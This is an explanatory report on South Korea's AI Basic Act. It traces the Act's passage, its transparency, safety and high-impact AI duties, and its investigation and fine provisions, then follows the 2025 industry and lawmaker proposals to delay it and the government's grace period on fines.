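# Industry pushback and the 2025 proposals to delay South Korea's AI Basic Act

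## What the law would require of companies from January 2026

South Korea's AI Basic Act (the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust) is a general law on artificial intelligence that took effect on 22 January 2026. During 2025, internet companies, startups and their trade associations asked for more time, arguing that the law's duties were unclear and costly. The government kept the start date but promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

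### How the Act came about

The Act was the National Assembly's second attempt at an AI law. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, traces the idea to a government AI strategy of December 2019. Eleven bills followed in the Assembly that sat from 2020 to 2024, and a subcommittee merged them in February 2023. The merged bill contained a clause letting companies release AI first and face regulation later. Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, and the bill lapsed when the session ended.

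In the next Assembly, members filed 19 bills. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), five came from the conservative party then in government, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides together. Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party sponsored one of the twelve, and in April 2025 also announced the best-known proposal for delay, an amendment to postpone the Act's main duties for three years (the Hwang bill).

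The Assembly's Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee merged the 19 bills on 26 November 2024, dropped the clause that had caused the earlier bill to fail, and changed the term "high-risk AI" to "high-impact AI". The plenary passed the merged bill on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the vote came amid the turmoil over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law and his impeachment. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, leaving a year to prepare before it took effect.

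### The committee, the ministry and the decree

The committee handles every bill on the Act and questions the ministry that administers it. AI is rarely its main concern. Fights over the public broadcasters dominate its work, which is why, by Park's count, eleven of its twenty members are former journalists and three have a background in science or technology.

The Ministry of Science and ICT administers the Act. It drafts the enforcement decree, the government regulation that fills in details the Act leaves open, and publishes accompanying guidelines. It also decides whether a system is high-impact when a company asks, collects safety reports on the largest models, and inspects and fines companies. The start date is set in the statute, so only the Assembly can change it, and a bill to do so must first pass the committee.

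Articles 31 to 35, the five that the Hwang bill would have postponed, each leave some of their content to the decree or to a ministry notice. According to Park, this is because the ministry wanted a law quickly and put agreement between hostile camps ahead of a finished text. Most of the Act promotes the industry, with support for research, training data and data centers. Ministry officials hinted informally that the regulatory part was included to win votes from progressive lawmakers and avoid conflict with civic groups. At the last committee stage before the plenary, the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee argued for passing the bill first and fixing any gaps by amendment.

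Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, is not a neutral source, having advised the ministry against copying the EU model in 2021 and later worked with the presidential AI council that called for changes to the Act. But Shin & Kim, who were fairly optimistic about the law, also described the text as unfinished, telling clients in the week it passed that the scope of high-impact AI and the standards for compliance were still to come.

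The costs may also have surfaced so late because all 19 bills came from individual lawmakers. South Korea requires a regulatory impact assessment for government bills but not for lawmakers' bills, which, according to Park, is why ministries often leave it to lawmakers to propose a law.

Companies had a fixed start date, but the requirements in the decree were still changing. The ministry published a first draft in September 2025, and the final version came out on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect.

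### What Articles 31 to 35 require

The duties fall on "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop and provide AI or that offer products or services using AI that someone else developed. Foreign companies are included if their activity affects the South Korean market or users there.

**Article 31** sets transparency duties. A company whose product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI must tell users so in advance (paragraph 1). A company that provides generative AI must mark the output as AI-generated (paragraph 2). Anyone in the AI business who supplies synthetic sound, images or video that people could mistake for real must disclose that it is synthetic in a way users will clearly recognize. In an artistic work, the notice may take a form that does not spoil the work (paragraph 3).

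Paragraphs 2 and 3 overlap, since a fake video from a generative model falls under both. Park attributes this to a drafting error. The text is also unclear on whether an invisible, machine-readable watermark is enough or whether people must be able to see the label, which makes a large practical difference to a company selling an image generator. The article binds only businesses, so the private individuals who make most deepfakes with these tools have no duty under it.

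**Article 32** sets safety duties for very large models, defined as those whose total training computation exceeds a threshold that the Act leaves to the decree. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the ministry. The decree eventually set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and added two further conditions: the system must use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be able to broadly affect life, safety or basic rights. Park, writing in early 2026, found no South Korean model above the threshold and only a few American ones that probably were. Of the five articles, this one therefore gave domestic startups the least to worry about, although nobody could be sure of that until the decree set the threshold.

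**Article 33** requires each company to determine for itself, before release, whether its system is high-impact AI. A company that is unsure can ask the ministry for a ruling, and the ministry can consult an expert committee.

The definition is in Article 2 and has two parts, both of which a system must meet. It must have the potential to affect human life, safety or basic rights significantly, and it must operate in a listed area. In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the areas are:

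- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigation or arrest
- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility for a service
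- assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school
- any other area that the decree adds

Some of these entries, like the one on nuclear plants, are easy to apply. The entry on hiring and loans is much harder, because "such as" leaves it open-ended and the Act does not specify how much of the decision the AI has to make. Suppose a program ranks job applications and a recruiter then reads all of them. In 2025, a startup selling that program could not have learned from the Act whether the program was high-impact. The ministry's January 2026 guideline covers only fully automated hiring, so the program is not high-impact.

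A great deal hung on that answer, because **Article 34** holds the heaviest duties and they apply only to high-impact AI. The operator must:

- draw up and run a risk management plan
- be able to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data, as far as this is technically feasible
- draw up and run a plan to protect users
- put people in charge of overseeing the system
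- keep documents that prove all this

The National AI Committee, a policy body that the president chairs, can add further duties. The article is binding, but its second paragraph only lets the ministry "recommend" the detailed measures it publishes. A company that follows these measures presumably complies. It is less clear how far a company may depart from them, though one provision accepts equivalent measures if the decree recognizes them.

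It was also unclear who carried these duties. In Park's example, a developer builds hiring software, a startup resells it, a company uses it to recruit, and someone applies for a job there. Under the EU AI Act, the recruiting company has its own duties toward the applicant. The Korean Act has one broad category of operator and protects "users", meaning those who receive the AI product or service. The ministry's guidelines classed companies that use AI in their own business, like the recruiter, as users, though many readers had assumed they would count as operators. That freed a huge number of ordinary businesses from Article 34. The developer and the reseller still had duties to protect the recruiting company, but the article did little for the job applicant, whom the system judges. Park thinks this reading of the statute is wrong, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

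**Article 35** is much less strict. An operator offering a product or service that uses high-impact AI "shall endeavor" to assess its effect on people's basic rights beforehand. A company that skips the assessment faces no order or fine, but it has a commercial reason to do one, because public bodies buying high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been assessed. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes this use of public purchasing as relatively novel.

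### Investigations and fines

**Article 40** lets the ministry conduct fact-finding investigations. It may open one when it finds or suspects a violation, or when someone files a report or complaint. Officials can demand data, enter the company's premises and examine its business records. If they confirm a violation, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it. Asia Business Daily, in *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*, reported in April 2025 that this was widely seen as one of the most controversial provisions in the Act. The controversy is understandable, since a competitor or an angry customer can easily file a complaint, and a startup with ten employees has no compliance department to deal with inspectors.

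Administrative fines, which the ministry imposes without a criminal trial, come under **Article 43**. (The official list of the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) confirms this number and those of the other articles, and an amendment in January 2026 did not change them.) The cap is 30 million won, about $20,000. Shin & Kim give the exact grounds, of which there are three:

1. failing to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI (Article 31, paragraph 1)
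2. failing, as a foreign company above a certain size, to appoint a representative in South Korea (Article 36, paragraph 1)
3. disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation (Article 40, paragraph 3)

The ministry can therefore punish a failure under the first two grounds without first issuing a corrective order, because the failure is itself the violation. Any other punishable breach falls under the third ground, which requires a corrective order first.

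| Duty | Can the ministry investigate under Article 40? | Can it impose a fine? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice to users, Art. 31(1) | Not among the listed grounds | Yes, without a prior order |
| Labels on AI output, Art. 31(2) and (3) | Yes | Only if the company defies an order |
| Safety of very large models, Art. 32 | Yes | Only if the company defies an order |
| Checking whether a system is high-impact, Art. 33 | Not among the listed grounds | No |
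| Duties for high-impact AI, Art. 34(1) | Yes | Only if the company defies an order |
| Impact assessment, Art. 35 | Not among the listed grounds | No |
| Domestic representative, Art. 36(1) | Not among the listed grounds | Yes, without a prior order |

Press reports tend to simplify these penalties. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, wrote that failing to label generative AI could bring a penalty of up to 30 million won. That is right for the advance notice, but a company can be fined over the label on an image or a video only after an investigation, an order and its refusal to obey that order. The "no" beside Article 33 also needs qualifying. A company that wrongly decides its system is not high-impact is not fined for the mistake itself, but it will probably also have failed to follow Article 34, and the ministry can investigate that.

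The maximum fine under the EU AI Act is 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won, that would be 70 billion won, compared with a maximum of 30 million won under South Korea's law.

With a cap that low, fines can't have been larger companies' main worry. An order to suspend a service could cost far more than 30 million won, and so could building an Article 34 compliance system for a product that turned out not to need one.

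## From the first hearing to the three-year delay bill, February to June 2025

When the bill cleared the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December 2024, companies welcomed an end to the legal uncertainty and said that much now depended on the policy that followed, according to Asia Economy's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*. Two weeks later, the Korea Internet Corporations Association, which represents platform firms such as Naver and Kakao, published a much more critical paper, "Promotion Laws That Block Industry". The association's chairman, Park Seong-ho, made the same case at the National Assembly on 25 February 2025, when the committee held a public hearing on AI.

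### The request for two to three years

Park Seong-ho asked the Assembly to start the Act's promotional provisions first and phase in the regulatory ones after a grace period of about two to three years. His main reason, as reported in Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*, was that South Korea would be the first country to fully implement such a law. He said that starting with the regulation "could impose a heavy burden on the entire industry".

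He was right that South Korea's law would be the first of its kind in full effect. The law professor Sangchul Park also describes it that way. The EU passed its AI Act earlier but is phasing it in, so Korean companies would have nobody else's practice to copy.

The split also suited the platform firms. According to Sangchul Park, they supported the promotional half of the Act, which would still have taken effect on time, and worried about the regulatory half. They also had dominant positions to defend at home. In 2025 Naver held about 63% of the search market against Google's 30%, and Kakao had a near-monopoly in messaging.

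The association had made its economic argument in its December paper, which Asia Economy's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development* summarizes. It argued that the duties would cost money and staff time and slow product launches, while the Act offered too little technical and financial support in return. It also warned that the technological gap between countries could widen because the United States and Japan regulated AI more lightly. The association overstated at least one burden by counting impact assessments among the required procedures, although Article 35 only tells companies to "endeavor" to do them.

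On the day of the hearing, the ministry gave the committee figures from a government institute's March 2024 survey, which put South Korea 1.3 years behind the United States in AI technology, China 0.9 years behind, Europe 1.0 and Japan 1.5. The figures don't show that regulation caused the gap. Japan was further behind than Europe, and the survey predates both the EU's law and South Korea's.

Events abroad probably helped the association more. Canada's AI bill, which had influenced the Korean drafters and had used the term "high-impact AI" before they did, lapsed on 6 January 2025. Two weeks before the hearing, US Vice President JD Vance criticized the EU's approach at a summit in Paris. According to Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*, even French President Emmanuel Macron complained to CNN that month that Europe was falling behind because of its AI law.

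Delaying the AI Basic Act was one of many requests at the hearing, and it would not have addressed the others. These included military service exemptions for AI talent, an exemption from the 52-hour working week for researchers, and the release of more public data, such as court rulings. Park Seong-ho also criticized a separate set of platform rules that the Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, was promoting. He said the rules might keep Naver from offering an AI model that drew its answers from Naver's own blogs and maps, because the regulator could treat this as Naver favoring its own services. He added that such rules could provoke US tariffs.

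### "High-impact" and "significant impact"

Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University and president of the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Association, told the hearing that the problem was uncertain concepts such as "high-impact" and "significant impact". Both terms come from the definition in Article 2, which lists areas of use without specifying how large an effect must be to count as significant. The internet association had made the same point in practical terms in December, saying that a company in the early stages of developing a product can't tell whether the rules will apply to it.

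The Act does not make clear whether delivery and ride-hailing apps count as high-impact AI. "Transport" is on the list of high-impact areas, but the Act does not settle whether assigning a driver to a passenger counts as operating transport, or whether it affects anyone significantly. *AI Basic Act... Time to Move Beyond Regulation*, a January 2025 column in Asia Economy, raised the concern that companies like Baedal Minjok and Kakao Mobility, which use AI to plan routes and assign drivers, might have to disclose how their algorithms work. That concern was somewhat exaggerated, since Article 34 requires only an explanation in outline.

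Park Seong-ho said that if the ministry left the definition to lower-level rules, such as the enforcement decree, and case-by-case interpretation, companies would find it hard to respond quickly in a fast-changing field. Yet at the same hearing he asked the ministry to write labeling exemptions into those same rules. His objection was still a sound argument for more time, because the ministry had planned to finish the decree by the end of June 2025 but had not published even a first draft by then.

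On the day of the hearing, Choi's association also set up a group of 65 experts to study amendments to the Act. When asked about the criticism in early March, a senior ministry official came close to conceding it. The official said that AI was growing so rapidly that the government had decided to enact the law first and supplement it later, by amendment or decree. The official added that the experts were trying to define terms such as "high-impact", and that the ministry would also listen to industry and civic groups.

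Lee Hae-min, the opposition lawmaker who had proposed the term "high-impact AI", defended it in Asia Economy's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. She granted that "high-risk" and "high-impact" covered much the same industries, but argued that they differed in purpose, because a law about impact could protect everyone AI affects as well as its users. She gave the example of a celebrity whose voice someone had used to train a voice model. She had also deliberately left room for uses nobody could yet imagine.

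That explains why the definition is open-ended, but the rest of the Act does not provide what she wanted. As Sangchul Park points out, only the impact assessment, which companies can skip, protects affected people who are not users. Companies therefore faced a broad definition whose main justification was largely absent from the law.

In August 2025, DIGITIMES published a more modest case for leaving some things vague. The argument was that the law should clearly define whom it regulates but can leave their duties somewhat ambiguous, because very detailed rules may become overregulation. This division seems sensible, and by that standard the companies are right about the definition of high-impact AI, which determines whether the heaviest duties apply.

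### Would most generative AI count as high-impact?

Sangchul Park made the most alarming version of the complaint, telling ChosunBiz that the law "mostly classifies most generative AI as high-impact AI" (quoted in Hornyak, 2025, *Skepticism as South Korea Tackles AI Regulation*). If that were correct, Article 34 would have required risk plans, human oversight and record-keeping from the makers of ordinary chatbots and image generators.

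The Act's text does not support it. The definition of high-impact AI depends on where a system operates and how it can affect people, while the Act defines generative AI separately, by its function. A chatbot that drafts emails falls in none of the listed areas, so its provider only has to follow the transparency rules in Article 31. The same model may well be high-impact if it is used in a program that decides on loans, because of that use. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise treats generative AI labeling as a separate matter and says the high-impact rules do not apply to the providers of most AI systems. Sangchul Park himself lists high-impact AI and generative AI as separate categories with different duties in his 2026 article.

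In early 2025, it was reasonable to fear that many generative products would count as high-impact AI, though not that most already did. Customers can use a general-purpose model in almost any of the listed areas, so a developer could not rule out owing Article 34 duties if a hospital or bank built something on its model.

The January 2026 guidelines removed much of this worry by narrowing the high-impact category. The ministry said at the time that few existing uses qualified apart from fully self-driving cars.

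### Labels without clear exemptions

On labeling, Park Seong-ho told the hearing that the Act made it difficult to guarantee broad exemptions from the duties in Article 31, and that he hoped the decree would provide them. The article's allowance for artistic works changes only the form of the notice, but its fourth paragraph lets the decree set exceptions, so the ministry could address this complaint without going back to the Assembly.

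There was a good case for doing so. Sangchul Park notes that the duty to announce in advance that a product runs on AI has little value where users already know it. For example, someone who opens a chatbot learns little from a notice that it is one.

Startups asked who would have to apply the label. At an April meeting with the ministry, reported by Asia Business Daily, one representative described a startup that sells AI video editing to a film company. Under the draft the ministry was then discussing, the startup might have to tell the film company about the AI, but the film company would not have to tell its audience. If the film company removed the startup's watermark, the startup could still be liable. The startups wanted the duty to fall on whichever company was closest to the final viewer.

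The ministry was considering adding worked examples to its guidelines, but these would help only if they gave an acceptable answer. The startups eventually lost the argument. Under the January 2026 guidelines, a company that only sells what it made with AI is not an "AI business operator", so the film company does not have to label anything.

### Inspections on a complaint

Objections to Article 40 predate the Act. At the Legislation and Judiciary Committee's meeting on 17 December 2024, Park Jun-tae of the conservative People Power Party complained that the merged bill gave the ministry a power to investigate that was not in the original text. He said that adding it at that stage was not a desirable way to legislate. His objection was procedural, and he made it before companies had said much in public about abuse of the power.

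The minister, Yoo Sang-im, answered other critics that day by promising follow-up legislation. For instance, when a Democratic Party member objected to the broad exemption for military AI, Yoo said a separate law could deal with defense. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* records no such answer to Park Jun-tae. The committee approved the bill the same morning with the investigation power still in it.

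The internet association's December paper said that a simple complaint was far too low a threshold for an investigation compared with other laws. By the February hearing, there was a more specific worry that a company could file a false report and bring inspectors into a competitor's offices.

At the hearing, Park Seong-ho said the ministry had promised to use the power only within a "minimum scope", but he still asked lawmakers to make sure that companies' rights were protected. His caution made sense, because the promise did not change Article 40 and a later minister could drop it.

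In April the ministry made startups a firmer offer, saying that the decree might allow exceptions to investigations. The startups replied that exceptions without criteria would let officials decide case by case. One representative said that a malicious complaint could destroy a startup "in an instant" because the company would have to pull people off their work to respond. That sounds exaggerated for an inquiry that might find nothing, but an order to suspend a startup's only product could put the company out of business.

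### The Hwang bill

Hwang Jung-a, one of the few former scientists on the committee, introduced her amendment on 17 April 2025, seven weeks after the hearing. It had 14 sponsors, including Hwang. Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment to Basic Act on Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists it as Bill No. 2209896.

The bill would have postponed Articles 31 to 35 for three years, from January 2026 to January 2029. According to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025), Hwang argued that premature regulation might make South Korea lose its "golden opportunity" to become an AI power while global competition was intensifying. She wanted the country to concentrate on promoting the industry first. The bill was very close to what Park Seong-ho had requested. Its three-year delay was at the longer end of his range, but it set one date for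 all five articles, whereas he had suggested stages.

All other provisions would have taken effect on schedule, including three that companies disliked or had reason to watch: the requirement that large foreign companies appoint a domestic representative (Article 36), investigations (Article 40) and fines (Article 43).

In practice the last two would have had very little effect. The bill would have suspended every article whose breach the ministry can investigate, so there would have been no corrective orders to defy. The only fine left would have been the one for failing to appoint a domestic representative. For three years, South Korea's AI law could therefore have fined only foreign companies, which would have been awkward when the country was already worried about US tariffs.

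The bill appealed to companies mainly because it offered certainty, which no ministry promise could. It would also have allowed time for the ministry to write a decree and for companies to read it.

But the bill changed only the date, so "significant impact" would still have been undefined in 2029 unless somebody used the three years to define it. The bill also postponed duties that had little to do with the complaints about high-impact AI. Companies would have had no duty under the Act to label realistic fake videos until 2029, although the government had ordered a crackdown on sexual deepfakes in August 2024. A narrower bill could have suspended Articles 33 to 35 and kept the labeling duty. Asia Economy's *Considering Grace Period for AI Basic Act Fact-Finding Authority* reported in October that Hwang had later asked instead for a three-year grace period on investigations and fines for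 startups.

### Other bills and a new government

Lawmakers proposed several other amendments to the Act that spring. Digital Policy Alert lists one of 11 April on financial incentives, and its entry for 29 May concerns the bodies that govern AI policy. It also lists a bill of 17 June on intellectual property from Kim Ki-hyun and 12 others. It lists none of these as a proposal to delay the duties or reduce the fines. The bill in its entry for 13 June would instead have added a duty for AI companies to make efforts to disclose information.

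The prospect of a slow review was a more immediate problem for Hwang's bill than competition from other bills. Lee Jae-myung, her party's candidate, took office as president in the first week of June. Hwang told Yoo (2025), in *AI law revision may not proceed quickly*, that the Assembly was unlikely to review the bill soon because the new government had not yet worked out the details of its AI policy. Yoo's report appeared on 9 June, a little over seven months before the Act took effect.

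## The new government delays the fines and keeps the start date, June to November 2025

Lee Jae-myung took office on 4 June 2025, aiming to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. In *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, Choi, Ko and colleagues describe a program that covered infrastructure, talent, industrial support and legislation. An AI law fit that program as long as it did not hold Korean companies back.

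Lee chose people from the industry for two of the main posts in AI policy. He picked Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG AI Research, as science minister and Ha Jung-woo, the head of Naver's AI Innovation Center, as the first presidential secretary for AI (Ahn, 2025, *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*). Naver belonged to the association of platform firms that had asked in February for a delay of two to three years.

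At a hearing in September 2024, Bae had advised the committee to adopt a minimal set of standards for AI, to be refined and amended as discussion went on (The Korea Times, *Experts debate whether AI legislation should prioritize promotion or regulation*, 2024). He took much the same position as minister.

### The June paper and Bae's hearing

Before Bae arrived, the ministry had proposed a compromise in a report to the new president's planning team. It would suspend the fines "for some time" and write the decree so that the law strongly favored AI development. Yoo (2025), who saw a copy, reported on 18 June in *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time* that the ministry expected the suspension to have much the same effect as delaying the provision itself.

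Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that promised an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". That is true of the fines, since a company avoids them whether Article 43 is suspended or the ministry is simply not using it. But the promise overstates the measure, which leaves every duty in force. Articles 31 to 35 would still bind the company, whereas the Hwang bill would have postponed them.

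The ministry's plan allowed it to hold back fines without waiting for the Assembly, but Bae initially supported an amendment. At his confirmation hearing on 14 July, he said he favored revising the Act to suspend the fines before it took effect (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*). Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyunghoon* adds that he called for "phased regulation" and that the ministry and the planning team were discussing a grace period of up to three years.

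According to Asia Business Daily's *Confirmation Hearing Ends After 9 Hours*, one reason Bae gave for revising the Act was that it concentrated mainly on promoting industry. This is puzzling because it sounds like an argument for more protection, yet he proposed deferring the fines. He also said that the government had to prevent misuse strictly while keeping the burden on industry small.

By September the ministry was presenting the suspension of the fines as its own decision, made without amending the Act. It may have avoided an amendment because one would have had to pass the same committee before January, and the committee was in a fight over broadcasting bills. The hearing started three hours late because opposition lawmakers had attached placards to their laptops in that dispute.

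### The September draft

The ministry presented its first draft of the enforcement decree on 8 September, at the launch of the National AI Strategy Committee, the new name for the National AI Committee. Shin & Kim trace the change to Lee's campaign promise to lead AI governance himself, and note that the new body could also coordinate policy between ministries. The committee's program, set out in 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), had twelve areas, including "AI regulatory innovation".

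More than 80 outside experts had worked on the draft over 74 meetings. A ministry official summed up the result as "only the minimum necessary regulations", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The draft kept the law's reach small in several ways:

- It added no new areas to the Act's list of high-impact uses, although the Act allowed it to.
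- Companies did not have to announce or label AI that they used only internally, or where the use of AI was obvious.
- A company that had met a similar duty under another law would get credit for it under the AI Basic Act.
- If a developer had met its duties for high-impact AI, a company offering a service built on the system would generally count as having met them too.

Companies in sectors with a strong regulator benefit most from the credit for complying with other laws. A maker of diagnostic software that already manages its risks under the Digital Medical Products Act would not have to repeat that work, but a company selling hiring software has no comparable sector law to rely on. The ministry consulted the regulators for medicine, finance, nuclear safety and personal data, among others.

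Nine days later the ministry gave details of enforcement. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports that there would be no fines for at least a year, though officials could still investigate companies and order corrections. The grace period might vary by industry and company size. The ministry could skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence, or if someone had complained for personal gain or to obstruct officials.

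This partly addressed the startups' April objection to exceptions without criteria. The ministry said it had taken the criteria from existing laws on administrative investigations and civil petitions. Still, an official would have to judge a complainant's motives, and a rival with a selfish motive may be reporting a real violation.

### The October audit

During the committee's annual audit of the ministry on 29 October, Hwang Jung-a asked that ventures and startups be spared investigations and fines for about three years and be given a period to correct violations before being fined. Her April bill would have postponed the duties for all companies, but she now accepted the duties and sought relief only from their enforcement.

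According to Asia Economy, Bae accepted that startups felt real pressure over investigations and said the government was considering a pause. He said it was also considering a grace period of more than one year for fines.

To support her request, which covered only startups, Hwang cited a report on the Act published a month earlier by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) recommended warnings before fines, but for both domestic and foreign companies. It also criticized the Act for giving small companies priority in government support.

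The formal draft followed on 12 November, with public comment open until 22 December. It gave Hwang part of what she wanted, as the ministry confirmed that companies of every size would have at least a year without fines. The ministry had not yet agreed to a general pause in investigations. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea unveils draft AI decree*, noted that it had kept the other regulatory provisions despite industry requests.

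Yoo describes the suspension of fines as part of the decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release on the decree's articles, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, presents it separately, as something the ministry "plans to operate". If the suspension is outside the decree, a minister could extend or end it without changing any law, which gives the government flexibility but leaves companies less certain when planning three years ahead.

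### A hiring startup under each proposal

Suppose a startup sells software that reads job applications and rejects some of them without a recruiter looking. The software generates no text or images. Hiring is one of the Act's listed areas, and a rejection can matter a great deal to the applicant, so assume that the program is high-impact. (Nobody selling such a program in autumn 2025 could count on the narrower reading that came in January 2026.)

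The startup must tell its customers, the employers, that the program runs on high-impact AI. It must also meet the Article 34 duties, such as having a risk plan and a person in charge of oversight. Under the November draft, it must post the main points on its website, with that person's name and contact details, and keep the records for five years. Suppose it forgot to notify its customers and has no risk plan, and somebody complains on 22 January 2026.

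| | Duties under Articles 31 to 35 | Investigation of the missing risk plan | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as passed | In force | Yes, and the ministry can order a correction | Up to 30 million won at once for the missing notice; for the risk plan, only if the startup defies an order |
| Hwang bill | Postponed to January 2029 | None, since there is no duty yet | None |
| Hwang's October request | In force | None for about three years | None for about three years |
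| Fine grace period, as announced in November 2025 | In force | Possible, with a pause under consideration | None for at least a year |

Under the Act as passed, the startup's only relief is the year to prepare, and most of that year went by before a draft decree existed.

The Hwang bill would have postponed the compliance work itself until 2029. It applied to companies of any size, so a small company's larger competitors would have had the same delay.

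Hwang's October request would have kept all the compliance work in place but spared startups from inspections. That would have directly addressed their fear of malicious complaints, which suspending fines alone does not do. But the exemption would have required a definition of a startup, and a company that grew quickly might have lost its protection just as it became a more likely target for complaints.

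On paper, the grace period is worth the least to the startup, because it spares it only a small fine and leaves the compliance work in place. Its main value is that honest mistakes cost less. For example, the startup can ask the ministry whether its program is high-impact, but the answer may take 30 days, or 60 with an extension. If it asked on 22 January, it might wait until late March, but it would not risk a fine in the meantime for guessing wrong about the notice.

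A startup that ignored a corrective order during the grace period would not be fined during that period. The order would still be binding, and the ministry could presumably fine the startup if it still hadn't complied when the period ended.

The final terms were more lenient than the November version. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) reports that the ministry also held off on investigations, except in very serious cases such as loss of life or human rights violations.

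### Why a duty without a fine still matters

Even if the ministry is not fining anyone, a large employer that buys the startup's program will probably want a contract clause promising that the program complies with the AI Basic Act. If the startup signs without a risk plan, it has broken the contract, and the employer may be able to cancel or claim damages. The Hwang bill would have removed this problem by delaying the duty itself.

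Resellers have a further reason to ask for the documents. Under the draft decree, a company that resells the program without significantly changing it can rely on the startup's compliance with the main duties for high-impact AI, but only if the startup has actually complied.

A lawsuit is a less certain risk. A rejected applicant who sued for discrimination could cite the missing risk plan as evidence of carelessness. The startup would reply that the ministry reads the Act as protecting only the employer. A court might accept that argument, but a startup would not want to be the first to test it.

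Other laws still apply. Min, a privacy lawyer, argues that the grace period and the narrow scope leave the Act "largely an empty shell", and that real oversight will come from the Personal Information Protection Act. This matters for a hiring program, which mostly processes personal data, because the data protection regulator can act against the startup regardless of what the science ministry has promised about its own fines.

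### Objections from ITIF and CCIA

ITIF supported the Act's national strategy and most of its industrial policy but objected to nearly all of its regulation. It first criticized the definition of an "AI system", which covers AI-based systems that infer predictions, recommendations or decisions with varying degrees of autonomy. ITIF warned that this could include ordinary software, even statistical models in spreadsheets. It wanted the Assembly to limit the term to machine-learning systems with parameters "unknown to the provider or user".

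The objection is weaker than it looks, because Articles 31 to 35 apply only to AI systems that are also high-impact, generative or very large. The breadth could matter for a simple formula that scores loan applications, but a borrower rejected by a formula has as much reason to want an explanation as one rejected by a neural network. The phrase "or user" in ITIF's replacement wording would exclude very little, because hardly any customer knows the parameters of the software they buy.

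ITIF's criticism of Articles 33 to 35 is better. It argued that the articles check whether a company has followed a procedure, and that a company can produce all the right paperwork for a system that works badly. ITIF proposed that each ministry set measurable outcomes for its own sector and that the national standards institute design the tests. For the hiring startup, this might mean testing whether equally qualified men and women get through at similar rates. That would do more for applicants than a risk plan on a website, although people would argue about the right measure. The proposal would also have required the Assembly to rewrite three articles in under four months.

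The ministry could not change the Act's definitions by decree. It offered criteria for deciding what was high-impact, including the severity and frequency of the risk, and said it would settle the details with the ministries responsible for each sector. It kept the paperwork but promised consulting and money toward the cost of certification and impact assessments. It had announced a grace period on fines on 17 September, twelve days before ITIF's report came out.

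CCIA, a Washington trade group whose members include large American technology companies, focused its comments on the draft decree on which companies should bear which duties. It complained that the term "AI business operator" blurred the line between developers, who build a system, and deployers, who put it into a service. It wanted the transparency duties and the main duties for high-impact AI to fall on deployers. It also said a deployer should count as the developer if it substantially modified a general-purpose model for a high-impact use that the original developer had not intended.

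There is a good argument for this, since a company that supplies a language model from California may not know that a Korean startup is using it to reject job applicants. But the proposal also suits CCIA's members, many of which are developers, because it would have put more of the work on their customers, including Korean startups that build on American models.

The ministry responded by doing nearly the opposite, letting a deployer rely on the developer's compliance. This avoids duplicate work but makes the developer's paperwork more important. CCIA also thought the rule requiring risk plans to be published went beyond the Act. The November draft kept that rule, with an exception for trade secrets.

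CCIA got the delay it asked for, at least for fines. It had pointed out that the decree and about 400 pages of guidelines would not be final before December, and had asked for six months without enforcement, or preferably a year.

Both groups also opposed using computing power to decide which models need safety measures under Article 32. CCIA added that the threshold would mostly cover American companies while leaving out comparable Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3, and that this might conflict with South Korea's trade commitments. The ministry replied that it had followed American practice in choosing 10^26 operations, the figure in California's law. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would have covered more American models.

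### Objections from civil society

Korean civil society groups thought the draft left AI "virtually" unregulated. In August 2025, Hyundai Steel put robotic patrol dogs into its Dangjin plant, and critics said the company was using them to monitor workers (Sangeun Lee, *S. Korea*, 2025). The robots would probably not count as high-impact AI, because the guidelines generally left out surveillance that does no direct harm to life or physical safety.

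That reading is hard to reconcile with the Act, whose definition of high-impact AI also covers effects on basic rights. Workplace surveillance is not on the list of areas, but the decree could have added it. The ministry answered in general terms that it wanted the minimum necessary regulation and that its guidelines should prevent any impression that the rules were expanding, which explains the choice but does not address the objection about workers' rights.

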